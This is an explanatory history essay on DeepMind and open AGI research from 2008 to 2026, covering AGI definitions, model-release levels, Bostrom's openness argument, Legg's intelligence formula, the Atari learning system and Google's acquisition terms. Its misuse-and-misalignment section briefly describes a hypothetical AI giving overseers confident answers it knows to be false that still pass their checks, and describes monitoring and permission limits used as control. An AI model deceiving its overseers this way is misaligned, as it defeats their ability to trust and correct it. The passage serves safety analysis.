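# DeepMind and open collaborative AGI research: their promises of broad benefit and safety, 2008 to 2026

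## What it means to open up AGI research, and why that can conflict with safety

DeepMind is an artificial intelligence laboratory that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in London in 2010 and that Google has owned since 2014. Its aim from the start was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Over the same years, other groups pursued that aim, or parts of it, in public. OpenCog published its code for volunteers to extend. OpenAI began in 2015 with a promise to share its research. EleutherAI and BigScience, two loose networks of volunteers and academics, trained language models and released them for free. DeepMind and these groups all promised to benefit people at large and to guard against harm, but they differed over how much of their work to share with outsiders.

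The disagreement is harder to follow than it looks, because its main words, "open" and "democratic" above all, each cover several things.

### What counts as AGI

Mark Gubrud and Legg coined the term "AGI" independently. Gubrud used it in a 1997 paper for systems that would rival the human brain and could replace human intelligence in almost any operation. Legg, who did not know the paper, suggested it in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel, who later started OpenCog. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), who include Legg, tell this history in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. They divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory and social cognition, and propose ranking a system on each against a sample of adults who finished secondary school. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) likewise ask whether a system matches "the cognitive versatility and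 proficiency of a well-educated adult".

OpenAI's 2018 Charter instead defines AGI by the work it can do, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition and a test of mental abilities can give different results. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave specialised job skills out of their score, and a system could take over a good deal of paid work while still failing to form lasting memories.

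In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test. No generally accepted test exists. That same month, the journalist George Musser found widely differing views among researchers in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to train on the entire internet first.

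A promise that takes effect "once AGI exists" has no fixed date, and sometimes the organisation that made the promise also wrote the definition of AGI.

### What there is to release

Most current AI systems are built on a neural network, a web of simple computing units joined by connections of varying strength. A training program sets those strengths automatically, using a huge collection of text, images or other data that the developer has gathered. For a language model, the program has the network guess the next token (a piece of text, often part of a word), compares the guess with the real one, and adjusts the strengths to make the next guess slightly better. After weeks or months of training on many thousands of specialised chips, the developer has a file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine what the model does. A shorter round of training, known as fine-tuning, then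 changes the model's behaviour, for instance so that it follows instructions or refuses to help with a weapon.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment whose advisory panel was nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, estimates that training a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Copying the file that contains the trained system costs almost nothing, which is why much of the argument about openness concerns that file.

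Developers can choose how much access to give outsiders. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels, from a model that no outsider can use to one released with all its components. Solaiman wrote it while at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Bengio and colleagues use a similar scale, and most of the examples below come from them.

| Release | Use | Modify | Inspect | Reproduce | Example |
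|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | No | No | No | No | Flamingo (DeepMind) |
| Hosted application | Through the developer's app | No | Only the outputs | No | Midjourney v7 |
| Programming interface | From one's own software | Sometimes, by fine-tuning on the developer's terms | Mostly the outputs | No | Claude 4, GPT-5 |
| Open-weight | On one's own machines | Yes | The parameters, but not the data behind them | No | DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 |
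| Fully open | On one's own machines | Yes | Parameters, data, code and training records | Yes, with enough computing power | BLOOM comes close, but its licence restricts some uses |

Everything above the open-weight row counts as a closed model, since outsiders depend on the developer's service. Companies often describe open-weight models as "open source", which overstates how open they are. Meta's Llama models, for example, have a restrictive licence and come without the training code. Outsiders can run and change such a model, but they cannot find out what data it was trained on, so they cannot tell whether it solved a test problem or had seen the answer in training. Even when a model is fully open, anyone who wants to reproduce it still has to pay for the chips.

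### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

Developers who release models often say that they are democratising AI. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, went through what companies meant by the phrase and found four separate aims. (One of the authors, Allan Dafoe, works at Google DeepMind.)

Democratising use means letting more people use the technology, as when Microsoft planned to put AI into every application. Democratising development means letting more people build and adapt it. Emad Mostaque, then head of the start-up Stability AI, defended the open release of an image generator by arguing that only the Vietnamese know what is best for people in Vietnam. Democratising profits means sharing them more widely. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, a company would commit in advance to donating a meaningful share of its profits if they ever passed a very high threshold,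 such as 1% of the world's economic output. Seger and colleagues also put Hassabis in this category because he said the benefits should go "to all of humanity, ideally", though he did not use the word democratisation. Democratising governance means giving more people influence over whether to build a system, who may use it and what risks are acceptable.

A project can do well on one of these and badly on another. Suppose a foundation trains a model that drafts letters for tenants in dispute with their landlords, and posts the weights, data and code online. Programmers in forty countries adapt it, so development has spread widely. But governance has not spread, because the foundation's three directors alone decided which countries' law to include and what the model should refuse to write, and tenants had no way to object.

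Seger and colleagues put governance before wider access. They argue that wider access is good only if the people it affects would choose it, and sometimes they would not. Their example is drug-discovery software, which few people need and which a user can easily turn towards new poisons. A public vote to keep the software in a few licensed laboratories, and to make the resulting medicines available to everyone, would be a democratic decision to restrict use.

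The argument is sound within limits, but it depends on a procedure that hardly exists. National legislatures' authority ends at their borders. Open consultations include only people who choose to take part, so they have a weak claim to represent anyone else. The paper presents assemblies chosen by lot, possibly drawn from the whole world, as more promising. Until such a body has real authority over a laboratory, "governance comes first" may in practice mean that the laboratory decides.

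"Democratization" is still a loose term. Sam Altman (2026) lists it first among OpenAI's commitments in *Our principles*, and uses it to mean both access for everyone and democratic decisions about AI. OpenAI can provide access by itself, but it would have to give up some control to make those decisions democratic.

### Misuse and misalignment

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a safety plan from Google DeepMind, distinguishes two main ways in which a very capable system could do severe harm. In misuse, a person deliberately uses the system to cause harm, such as a hacker who has it help attack critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the system itself pursues aims that its developers did not intend. For example, it might give its overseers confident answers that it knows to be false but that pass their checks. The plan sets aside honest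 mistakes by the system and "structural" harms, which arise from the actions of many parties with no single one at fault.

Under the plan, the developer guards against misuse by training the model to refuse harmful requests, watching for suspicious use, reserving dangerous abilities for vetted users, and protecting the weights from theft. To guard against misalignment, the developer first tries to train out bad aims. In case that fails, it also monitors the model and limits its permissions, as it would with an employee who might be a spy.

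Most of these measures work only while the model runs on machines that the developer controls. Once a stranger has the weights, the developer's monitoring and vetting no longer apply. The model keeps its trained refusals, but Bengio and colleagues report that further fine-tuning can remove them. Open release therefore clearly increases the risk of misuse. Its effect on the risk from misalignment is more mixed, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without supervision, but independent researchers can also study its internals and look for problems the developer missed.

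### The conflict

An open release cannot be undone. A hosting site can delete its copy, which will stop casual users, but anyone who has downloaded the model can keep it and pass it on. If the developer discovers a flaw, it can publish a corrected version but cannot make people switch. A developer that keeps its model closed can fix it for every user at once.

Open weights also have benefits that are just as real as the risks. People with little money can adapt an open-weight model to a minority language that no company serves, and a hospital can run one on its own computers so that patient records never leave the building. Far more researchers can test the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) focuses on the risks but also lists the diffusion of power as a benefit, because open weights let people outside a few rich countries and companies develop and evaluate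 AI themselves.

A developer can assess a release by its "marginal risk", the danger it adds to that from models and tools already in circulation. This is the right test for a single release, but many releases that each add a little danger can together add a lot. How much danger open models add compared with closed ones is still unclear, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

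Secrecy also has drawbacks. In *Clopen AI* (2016), Viktoriya Krakovna, who later joined DeepMind, described a split among people working on AI safety, many of whom justifiably feared a world in which a few people build AGI and decide its values. A laboratory that keeps its system closed can still monitor, repair and withdraw it. But it can also use the system however it likes, and outsiders have to take its word about the risks.

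Restricting access to AI research does not always work. Seger and colleagues recall that Meta limited its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, but that the weights appeared on a public file-sharing network a week later. Google researchers, citing possible abuse, withheld the code for a technique that clones the look of an image, but one person rebuilt it in 11 days.

### Bostrom on openness now and openness later

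The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the fullest early analysis of this conflict in his 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He thanks Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman for comments, so DeepMind's founders knew the argument long before they had anything close to AGI to withhold.

Bostrom uses "openness" mainly to mean the prompt publication of code, algorithms and scientific ideas. He finds it good on the whole in the short term, because one person's use of an algorithm takes nothing away from another's, so free release spreads existing techniques at little cost. The medium-term effect is less clear, because a general rule of openness might weaken the incentive to pay for research. Bostrom also notes that laboratories can have a self-interested reason to allow publication. Talented researchers want to publish and build a reputation, so a laboratory that wants to hire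 them has to let them. A laboratory's publishing record is therefore weak evidence that it is trying to benefit the public.

Bostrom uses "long term" to mean the period when AI systems at or above human level are approaching, and he considers two problems. The control problem is how to build AI that does what its designers intend. The political problem is how to ensure that whoever holds such AI uses it for the common good. Openness could speed up progress, but he thinks this effect is modest. He worries more that it would make the race closer, because nobody is far ahead if everyone has the same algorithms. Suppose the leading team needs six more months to build and test its safety controls after the rest of the system works. With a long lead, it can take that time. In a close race, waiting that long would let a less careful team finish first, and the more competitors there are, the more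 likely one of them is to go ahead without safeguards. The same problem arises if a safe system runs much slower than an unsafe one.

Openness is attractive as a response to the political problem because it makes it less likely that one small group will capture the benefits. Elon Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI. Bostrom accepts the point but argues that when ideas are free, the lead goes to those with the most computing power, which favours people who are already rich and powerful. A world with many independent owners of advanced AI may also find it harder to agree on limits. He doubts that many AI systems would keep one another in check, because systems built from the same public code may share the same flaw.

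Bostrom's best argument for openness concerns outside scrutiny. A team finds out quickly if its system is less capable than it believed, because the system fails at its tasks, but it may get no such warning if the system is less safe than it believed. Outsiders, who have less reason to be optimistic, could therefore help safety research more than they help the race. Bostrom judges each kind of openness separately. Sharing safety techniques is "unambiguously good", provided that it does not give away too much else, and openness about goals and governance is generally welcome. Openness about code and science is harder to judge, and the answer may change over time. A project could publish freely while AGI is distant and stop as it gets closer. But if a laboratory can stop being open whenever it chooses, its present openness does not guarantee that it will share anything later.

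In 2017, Bostrom assumed that a group with free access to the ideas would still have to find its own computing power. A group that downloads trained weights gets the result of someone else's computing, so a release now gives away more than he had in mind. The race has also tightened since then. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* puts open-weight models six to twelve months behind the best closed ones. The six months of extra safety work that Bostrom used as an example would take up at least half of that lead, and rival closed laboratories may be closer still. His argument against openness near the end of the race is, if anything, stronger now, but it is much less clear that any single laboratory could regain time for safety work by keeping its own models closed.

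A project's own claim to be open or responsible settles little. It is more useful to ask what it promised, to whom, and which of the four kinds of democratisation the promise covered. Other useful questions are what it released and what it kept back, who could overrule the people in charge and whether anyone ever did, and what safety work it did in a form that outsiders could check.

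## 2008 to 2014: DeepMind and OpenCog set out to build AGI

DeepMind and OpenCog grew out of the same small circle of researchers. Before his doctorate, Shane Legg worked at Webmind, Ben Goertzel's start-up. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, gave Legg a $10,000 prize for his research and in 2008 sponsored researchers and engineers to work on OpenCog. Goertzel put the OpenCog software online for anyone to use. Legg founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, and the company said little about its work for several years.

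### DeepMind's founders and their plan

Hassabis and Legg met in 2009 at a neuroscience unit of University College London. Hassabis had designed video games before he took a doctorate in neuroscience. In 2010 they founded DeepMind with Suleyman, who came from public policy. Its mission had two steps: solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else. The second step is a vague promise of broad benefit. It doesn't specify who would benefit from the technology, use it, profit from it or govern it.

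DeepMind's money came from private investors, including Peter Thiel and the venture firm Founders Fund, the Hong Kong firm Horizons Ventures, Elon Musk, and Jaan Tallinn, an engineer behind Skype who also advised the company. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 and agreed to an ethics board. Around that time, an interviewer wanted to ask Legg about the board and whether his views on the risks of AI had changed. Legg replied that the company was not talking to the media.

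DeepMind was never completely secret, though. Legg put the company's name on a public research paper in 2011, and in 2013 the company published its first famous result in enough detail for others to reproduce it. Outsiders could learn a good deal about its algorithms, but very little about its plans.

### Legg's measure of intelligence

Three years before DeepMind existed, Legg had already worked out what "solving intelligence" might mean. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, reviewed definitions from psychology and AI and boiled them down to one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Marcus Hutter was Legg's doctoral supervisor. They then turned the sentence into a formula:

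Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over all environments μ

- π is the agent, meaning anything that chooses actions on the basis of what has happened so far. It could be a program, a dog or a person pressing buttons.
- μ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many heads two coins will show and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, an agent that always guesses one head wins half the time. The sum covers every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never total more than 1.
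- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of description halves it.

Suppose there were only two environments, a guessing game that takes 3 bits to describe and chess, which takes 10. (Real descriptions would be far longer.) A perfect chess machine that earns nothing in the guessing game scores 1/1,024, or about 0.001. A modest learner that earns 0.5 in the guessing game and nothing at chess scores 0.5/8, or about 0.06. Legg and Hutter likewise say that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, has a very low score, lower than that of a simple program that just remembers which action earned the most reward after each observation.

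The weights are the most debatable part. There are infinitely many environments, so the formula cannot count them all equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. For example, an intelligent person asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the breadth of the measure but rejects this justification for the weights. The objection has force, because preferring simple explanations may be a good habit for an agent, but it does not follow that the agent's score should depend mostly on simple environments rather than complex ones such as a hospital. The weights also depend on the programming language that K assumes. Legg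 and Hutter reply that changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits to K, and that this number is small for any reasonable choice. But a difference of only 20 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

No computer can calculate K exactly, so nobody can calculate an agent's exact score. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, would get the highest possible score by considering every environment consistent with its experience, but it can't be computed either. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, the 2011 paper that carried DeepMind's name, Legg and Veness tried to turn the definition into a practical test.

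The formula takes the reward in each environment as given, whatever that reward is for. An agent with a very high score would therefore be good at reaching almost any goal, including a harmful one, which was an uncomfortable implication for a company with DeepMind's mission.

### Legg on the risk of extinction

In June 2011, Legg answered written questions about the dangers of AI. He gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, provided that no global catastrophe stopped progress, and a 10% chance by 2018. He called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen close behind. When asked how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction, he put the chance of extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

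Legg was also asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably safe before they try to build AGI. He saw this as a chicken-and-egg problem, because researchers did not agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level system would work, so an abstract analysis of its safety would be "very shaky". This was a reasonable point about the science of 2011, and it suited a company that intended to build AGI. It would have been a stronger defence of DeepMind's course if Legg had named a level of understanding at which building had to stop until safety work caught up.

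Legg thought awareness of the risk was too low, but he feared that as it rose, large companies or governments might "secretly panic" and start an arms race. That fear could give a laboratory a reason to keep quiet about its progress, although Legg did not draw that conclusion.

The last question was what milestone would mean human-level AI was at most five years away. Legg answered that a machine would have to learn a very wide range of games from raw sensory input and transfer what it understood from one game to another. DeepMind soon began working on the first of these.

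### How the Atari system learned

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks to play seven games from the Atari 2600, a home console popular around 1980. They used a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, in this case based on changes in the game's score. They did not tell the program what a ball or a spaceship was, whereas earlier programs had relied on hand-designed features, such as a separate channel for each screen colour.

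The researchers converted each frame of the screen to greyscale, shrank it and cropped it to 84 by 84 pixels. They fed the network the last four frames together, because a single frame cannot show which way a ball is moving.

The output was one number for each available action, of which a game had between 4 and 18. Each number, called a Q-value, predicted how many points the program would collect from then on if it took that action now and played as well as possible afterwards. Points counted for less the further in the future they were. The program usually took the action with the highest number. At the start of training, it acted entirely at random. Over the first million frames, the share of random moves fell to 10%, and it stayed there so that the program would keep trying new things.

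At first the predictions were worthless. The program improved them by comparing each one with what came next:

target = r + γ × (highest Q-value on the next screen)

Here r is the reward just received and γ (gamma) is a number below 1 that discounts future rewards. Suppose the network predicts 5 points for moving left. The program moves left and gains 1 point, and the network's best prediction from the new screen is again 5. With γ at 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. The prediction of 5 was too low, so training adjusts the network's parameters to shrink the squared difference between 5 and 5.5. The target is partly a guess, but it includes the point actually scored. Over millions of such corrections, the predictions for earlier moves come to reflect the points those moves later make possible.

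Researchers knew that this kind of learning could become unstable when a neural network made the predictions. Consecutive frames look almost alike, and the program's current behaviour affects which frames come next. If it starts moving left more often, its training data fills up with scenes from the left of the screen. Mnih and colleagues addressed this with experience replay, an idea from the early 1990s. The program stored its most recent million frames of play, with the actions and rewards, and at each step it learned from 32 moments drawn at random from that store. This mixed old and new experience and let the program learn from the same moment many times. They had no mathematical proof that the method would be stable, but it was stable in all their experiments.

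They compared the results with an expert human player's median score after about two hours of play on each game. The last column below uses a formula that DeepMind used in 2015: 100 × (program − random play) / (human − random play). Random play counts as 0% and the human as 100%.

| Game | Random play | Program (average) | Human | Program as a share of human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 | 560% |
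| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 | 232% |
| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 | 128% |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 53% |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 | 11% |
| Q*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 6% |

The program beat the human player on three games and did very badly on three others. Mnih and colleagues describe its performance on Beam Rider as close to human, which is generous for a score about halfway between random play and the human's. They attribute the weak results to the need for long-term strategy in those games. Their program outscored the other learning programs on every game except Space Invaders, where one with a hand-built object detector did better.

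In February 2015, a year after the sale to Google, DeepMind published a larger study in *Nature* that covered 49 games. This version calculated its targets with a copy of the network that the program updated only occasionally, so the targets did not shift with every correction. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) report in *From Pixels to Actions* that the program beat earlier machine-learning methods on 43 of the games and reached at least 75% of a professional games tester's level on more than half. In Breakout, it learned to tunnel through one end of the wall so that the ball bounced behind the bricks and cleared them from the back. Its performance collapsed when the researchers switched off experience replay.

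*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts 29 successes and describes them as games in which the system exceeded human-level performance. That overstates the result, because the threshold for success was 75% of the tester's level. Games with rare rewards, such as Montezuma's Revenge, remained difficult, according to the same survey. A program that explores by pressing buttons at random may never make the long series of correct moves needed to earn its first points, and without points it has nothing to learn from.

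The 2015 system used the same design and settings for every game, which was new and impressive. But DeepMind trained a fresh network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on one game could not play another well. The system had therefore gone a long way towards the first half of Legg's milestone, learning many games from raw input, but had not achieved the second half, transferring understanding between them. In 2020, a later DeepMind system passed the human benchmark on all 57 games of a standard Atari set.

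### OpenCog's design

OpenCog began with nearly the opposite idea of how to build a mind. In January 2008, Goertzel's company Novamente released the source code of its proprietary AI engine, which became the basis of OpenCog. The licence lets anyone use and change the software, but people who distribute a modified version, or run one as an online service, must share their changes. Volunteers joined, some through Google Summer of Code, a programme in which Google pays newcomers to work on open-source projects. Google was therefore supporting OpenCog some years before it bought DeepMind, a closed project.

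OpenCog is built around a shared store of knowledge called the AtomSpace. It holds "atoms", which stand for things, concepts and the relations between them, each with values such as how likely a statement is to be true. Several different programs read from the store and write to it. For example, given the statements that Rex is a dog and that dogs usually chase balls, a logic program can add the statement that Rex will probably chase a ball, with a probability and a degree of confidence. Another evolves short pieces of code to carry out tasks, by keeping and varying the ones that work. A third uses a kind of internal economy to divide up processing time, because the number of possible inferences soon becomes unmanageable. Other parts handle language, and drives such as a need for energy or company.

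Goertzel hoped that these methods would help one another when one got stuck, and that general intelligence would emerge from the combination. A person can read much of the AtomSpace directly, which is one of its attractions for safety. The Atari network's knowledge, by contrast, was a mass of numbers that nobody had written and that were hard to interpret.

OpenCog produced working software. Its developers used it to control characters in virtual worlds, and from 2013 it supplied AI to Hanson Robotics, a maker of humanlike robots. By late 2017, more than fifty companies, including Huawei and Cisco, reportedly used it. It has also supported a long series of research papers. But it did not reach human-level intelligence, and it never had a success like DeepMind's with Atari, where one method beat the best earlier results across dozens of tasks that others could rerun.

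DeepMind and OpenCog had different theories of intelligence, and DeepMind had far more money, so comparing them is not a fair test of openness against secrecy. DeepMind's method also benefited more from faster chips. OpenCog relied on support from the Hong Kong government, Hong Kong Polytechnic University, Hanson Robotics and the foundation of the financier Jeffrey Epstein, among others. Its free code attracted contributors but did not bring in the money for a large full-time team.

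### Would open development make AGI friendlier?

Goertzel had been arguing for openness for some time. His website collects writings on the subject and points to a petition for transparent AI and a 2008 paper on open-source AI by the researcher Bill Hibbard. Goertzel and Pitt (2012) make the argument most fully in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*. "Friendly" is a term from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, for advanced AI that acts with human benefit in mind. Goertzel and Pitt doubt that anyone can guarantee friendliness, because proof would need a formal definition of it, and they cite Legg's 2006 blog posts on how hard that is. They therefore look for ways to make friendliness more likely.

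They admit that their preference for open development is an intuition, and they give three main reasons for it. They distrust any self-appointed elite that claims to know what is best for everyone. They expect public code to get better criticism, quoting the open-source maxim "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." And they think secrecy gives poor protection, because a closed group's leaders may go bad, an outsider may seize the project by force, or a member may defect with the work.

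Events such as the leak of Meta's first LLaMA model have supported the last of these. But a leak is not a reason to publish, since a laboratory can improve its security instead.

The argument about criticism works well for ordinary software, where a programmer can often find a fault by reading the code. It applies fairly well to OpenCog, whose statements are readable and whose goals are explicit, but less well to a system like DeepMind's. The code that trains an Atari network is short, and someone could check every line without learning what the trained network will do in an unfamiliar situation. Outsiders would also need the network's parameters, and the time and skill to test them. Bostrom's later point about overconfident developers is still a reason to let them try, but a public project benefits from outside criticism only if enough capable people examine it.

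Goertzel and Pitt take seriously the objection that terrorists could copy an open AGI project and turn it into something terrible. They observe that plenty of dangerous knowledge is already public but terrorist groups make little use of it, apparently because their members can seldom turn advanced research into working technology. They admit that nobody can say how much protection this lack of skill gives. It gave more in 2012 than it does now. OpenCog's code was a set of components for an AGI that nobody had yet managed to build, so a malicious group would have had to finish the research, whereas today it can download a trained model.

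Their nine proposals are mostly about how to raise an AGI rather than how to license it. Developers should

1. give the system the capacity for several kinds of ethical understanding, from empathy to explicit reasoning;
2. teach it ethics in stages, as one would a child;
3. give it stable goals, arranged in a hierarchy;
4. keep its early self-improvement slow and involve people in it;
5. connect it closely to the "Global Brain", their name for humanity and its information networks;
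6. help people with opposed views to reach agreement on the values it should have;
7. create a community of AGIs that can correct one another;
8. develop the theory of AGI ethics alongside the software; and
9. build advanced AGI sooner rather than later.

The sixth proposal comes closest to democratic governance. Goertzel and Pitt wanted people who disagree to work through possible futures together until each side could recognise the essentials of its own view in the result, rather than simply averaging everyone's opinions. One of their models is a process that helped South Africans negotiate a peaceful end to apartheid, and they mention that the New Zealand police let the public help draft a law on a wiki in 2007. This goes well beyond anything in DeepMind's early mission. But publishing code does not create such a process, and OpenCog had not built one. In 2012 its virtual characters acted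 on drives for energy, certainty and company, which Goertzel and Pitt say they had not chosen to promote friendliness. OpenCog also still lacked the planned tool for sharing one system's thoughts with another, which would have helped a community of AGIs regulate its members.

A deeper problem with the community idea, which Goertzel and Pitt partly concede, is that the other AGIs could not stop one that suddenly became much more capable while its values changed. Goertzel and Pitt hope that a large group of similar systems would together keep enough resources to respond. But similar systems may share a flaw, as Bostrom later warned.

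Goertzel and Pitt defended their ninth proposal by arguing that computers and programming tools kept improving, so the same ideas would lead to faster progress in ten years than they did then. Starting serious work early, while progress was slow, would give ethical theory time to keep up, whereas careless developers with powerful hardware might rush ahead if work started late. They also thought that governments would not be able to ban AGI research, because the economic benefits would be too tempting and violations too hard to detect.

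This argument holds only if the early work is on the kind of system that eventually succeeds, so that its lessons carry over, and if ethical research grows along with it. But the rapid advances came from large neural networks rather than OpenCog's approach, and Goertzel and Pitt complained that AGI ethics got little attention. Starting early can also bring the dangerous period forward by drawing in competitors. Goertzel and Pitt describe a case in which two teams use copies of the OpenCog code, one to build a cautious guardian that holds back further AGI development and the other to launch a self-improving AGI as fast as possible. Open code would help both teams, and nothing in the nine proposals ensures that the cautious one would finish first.

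The Singularity Institute had helped found OpenCog, but by then it preferred closed approaches and no longer supported the project. The institute hoped for provable safety, whereas Goertzel and Legg both expected to learn how to make AGI safe largely by building it. The two men disagreed about who should be able to observe that work.

### From OpenCog to SingularityNET

In 2017, OpenCog became a founding member of SingularityNET, which Goertzel founded and still heads. SingularityNET is an online market where developers offer AI programs and customers pay for them with a digital currency. It runs on a blockchain, a shared ledger kept by many computers instead of one company. In the first sale of the currency, demand far exceeded supply.

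This changed what the open side promised. OpenCog had offered people the chance to develop AGI. SingularityNET added a chance to earn money from AI without going through a large technology company. Of the four kinds of democratisation, these promises covered development and profits. A market is weaker as a form of governance because it gives the most influence to those with the most to spend and excludes people who are affected by an AI system but don't buy or sell there.

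By 2021, part of the OpenCog community was writing a new version of the software, Hyperon, while others kept using the old one, now known as OpenCog Classic, according to *Reflective Metagraph Rewriting as a Foundation for an AGI "Language of Thought"* (2021). Hyperon keeps the AtomSpace but adds a programming language called MeTTa. Programs in MeTTa are stored in the same form as the system's other knowledge, so the system can in principle inspect and rewrite its own methods of thinking. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) presents Hyperon as a modern foundation that can run at much larger scale, and shows how it would fit into the commercial software of TrueAGI, a related company.

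The OpenCog code is still free to download, and the project still aims to build AGI at the human level and beyond. Eighteen years after the first release, the project has kept its promise to work in public. Its larger promise was that an open community would build AGI and steer it towards friendliness. That remains untested because the community has not built a powerful enough system.

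## 2014 to 2021: DeepMind's attempts to put its work under independent oversight

When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in January 2014, they tried to prevent Google from having sole control of any AGI they built. They made an ethics board a condition of the sale. Later they let outside reviewers examine their work with hospitals and spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would make DeepMind more independent of its owner. Google ended those negotiations in April 2021. The companies kept their contracts secret, so much of this history comes from what unnamed insiders told journalists. The hospital project left a better public record because a regulator investigated it.

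### The terms of the sale

Google was paying more than $500 million for DeepMind, and its promise of an ethics board became public through a leak. Two people familiar with the deal told Amir Efrati about the board, and he reported it in The Information's *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (2014).

The promise seems to have influenced the founders' choice of buyer. Jaan Tallinn, one of DeepMind's early investors, told The Guardian in 2017 that, to his knowledge, Google's offer was not the best financially. He said DeepMind accepted it partly because Google promised "a neutral ethics and safety board", though he had not seen the details of the negotiations. The founders also reportedly obtained a promise that Google would not use their technology for military purposes. (Google's own public pledge not to build AI for weapons dates from 2018, and the company dropped it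 in 2025.)

The fullest account of the terms comes from Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article for The Economist's magazine *1843*. Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating. He could be demanding because DeepMind still had plenty of cash and he planned to fund research by designing games. He wanted Google's money and computing power, but he wanted DeepMind to remain a separate entity in London. According to one person familiar with the transaction, the two companies signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which senior London barristers had drafted. It prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property. If DeepMind ever created AGI, a panel called the Ethics Board would control the core technology.

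The agreement was a strong protection on paper, because DeepMind could take Google to court for breaking it, whereas Google could ignore advice from an ethics committee. But Google owned DeepMind. A sole shareholder can normally replace the directors who would decide whether to sue, and a parent company and its subsidiary can agree to change a contract between them. Unless the agreement guarded against both, it would hold only as long as Google was willing to keep it. Members of the public, who would have to live with the AGI, generally cannot enforce a contract between two companies.

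It was also unclear when the board's power would begin, because the two companies could disagree about what counted as AGI. Suppose DeepMind built a system that could write most of Google's software but could not learn an unfamiliar job as a person can. Google could say this was not AGI and use it, then say the same about the next system, so the board might never have anything to control.

Another source told Hodson that all three founders sat on the board. The founders understood the technology better than almost anyone, but they could hardly be neutral about their own work. DeepMind declined to answer detailed questions about the agreement and said only that ethics oversight had been a priority "from the earliest days".

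### An ethics board that outsiders could not see

Accounts of the ethics board describe only one meeting, in 2015, at the headquarters of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. In January 2016, at a press conference about DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, The Guardian asked Hassabis whether he would make any information about the board public. "We have convened our ethics board, that's progressing very well," he replied. He said that the board was internal, that its main purpose at that stage was to educate its members, and that nothing major enough to announce had happened yet.

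A year later, DeepMind still would not say who was on the board or what it discussed. A spokesperson said that experts from other fields needed time to learn about AI. Nick Bostrom defended the company to The Guardian, saying that for a board concerned with long-term questions, working well mattered more than working fast. He could not think of another small group that had set up such a mechanism when a large company bought it. His argument is a fair defence of slow progress, but it does not explain why the members' names had to be secret. Lucid.AI, a start-up in Texas, had a six-person ethics board with a public presence, and Bostrom generally favoured openness about governance.

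A more practical reason the board stalled may have been that its members could become competitors. Musk hosted the 2015 meeting, and in December of that year he helped found OpenAI, a direct competitor. Few outsiders know enough to judge an AGI project, and some of those who do may want to start or fund one themselves. DeepMind and Google had good reason to be careful about showing such people their plans. They could have looked for members with no stake in AI, but these would have needed the long education that DeepMind described.

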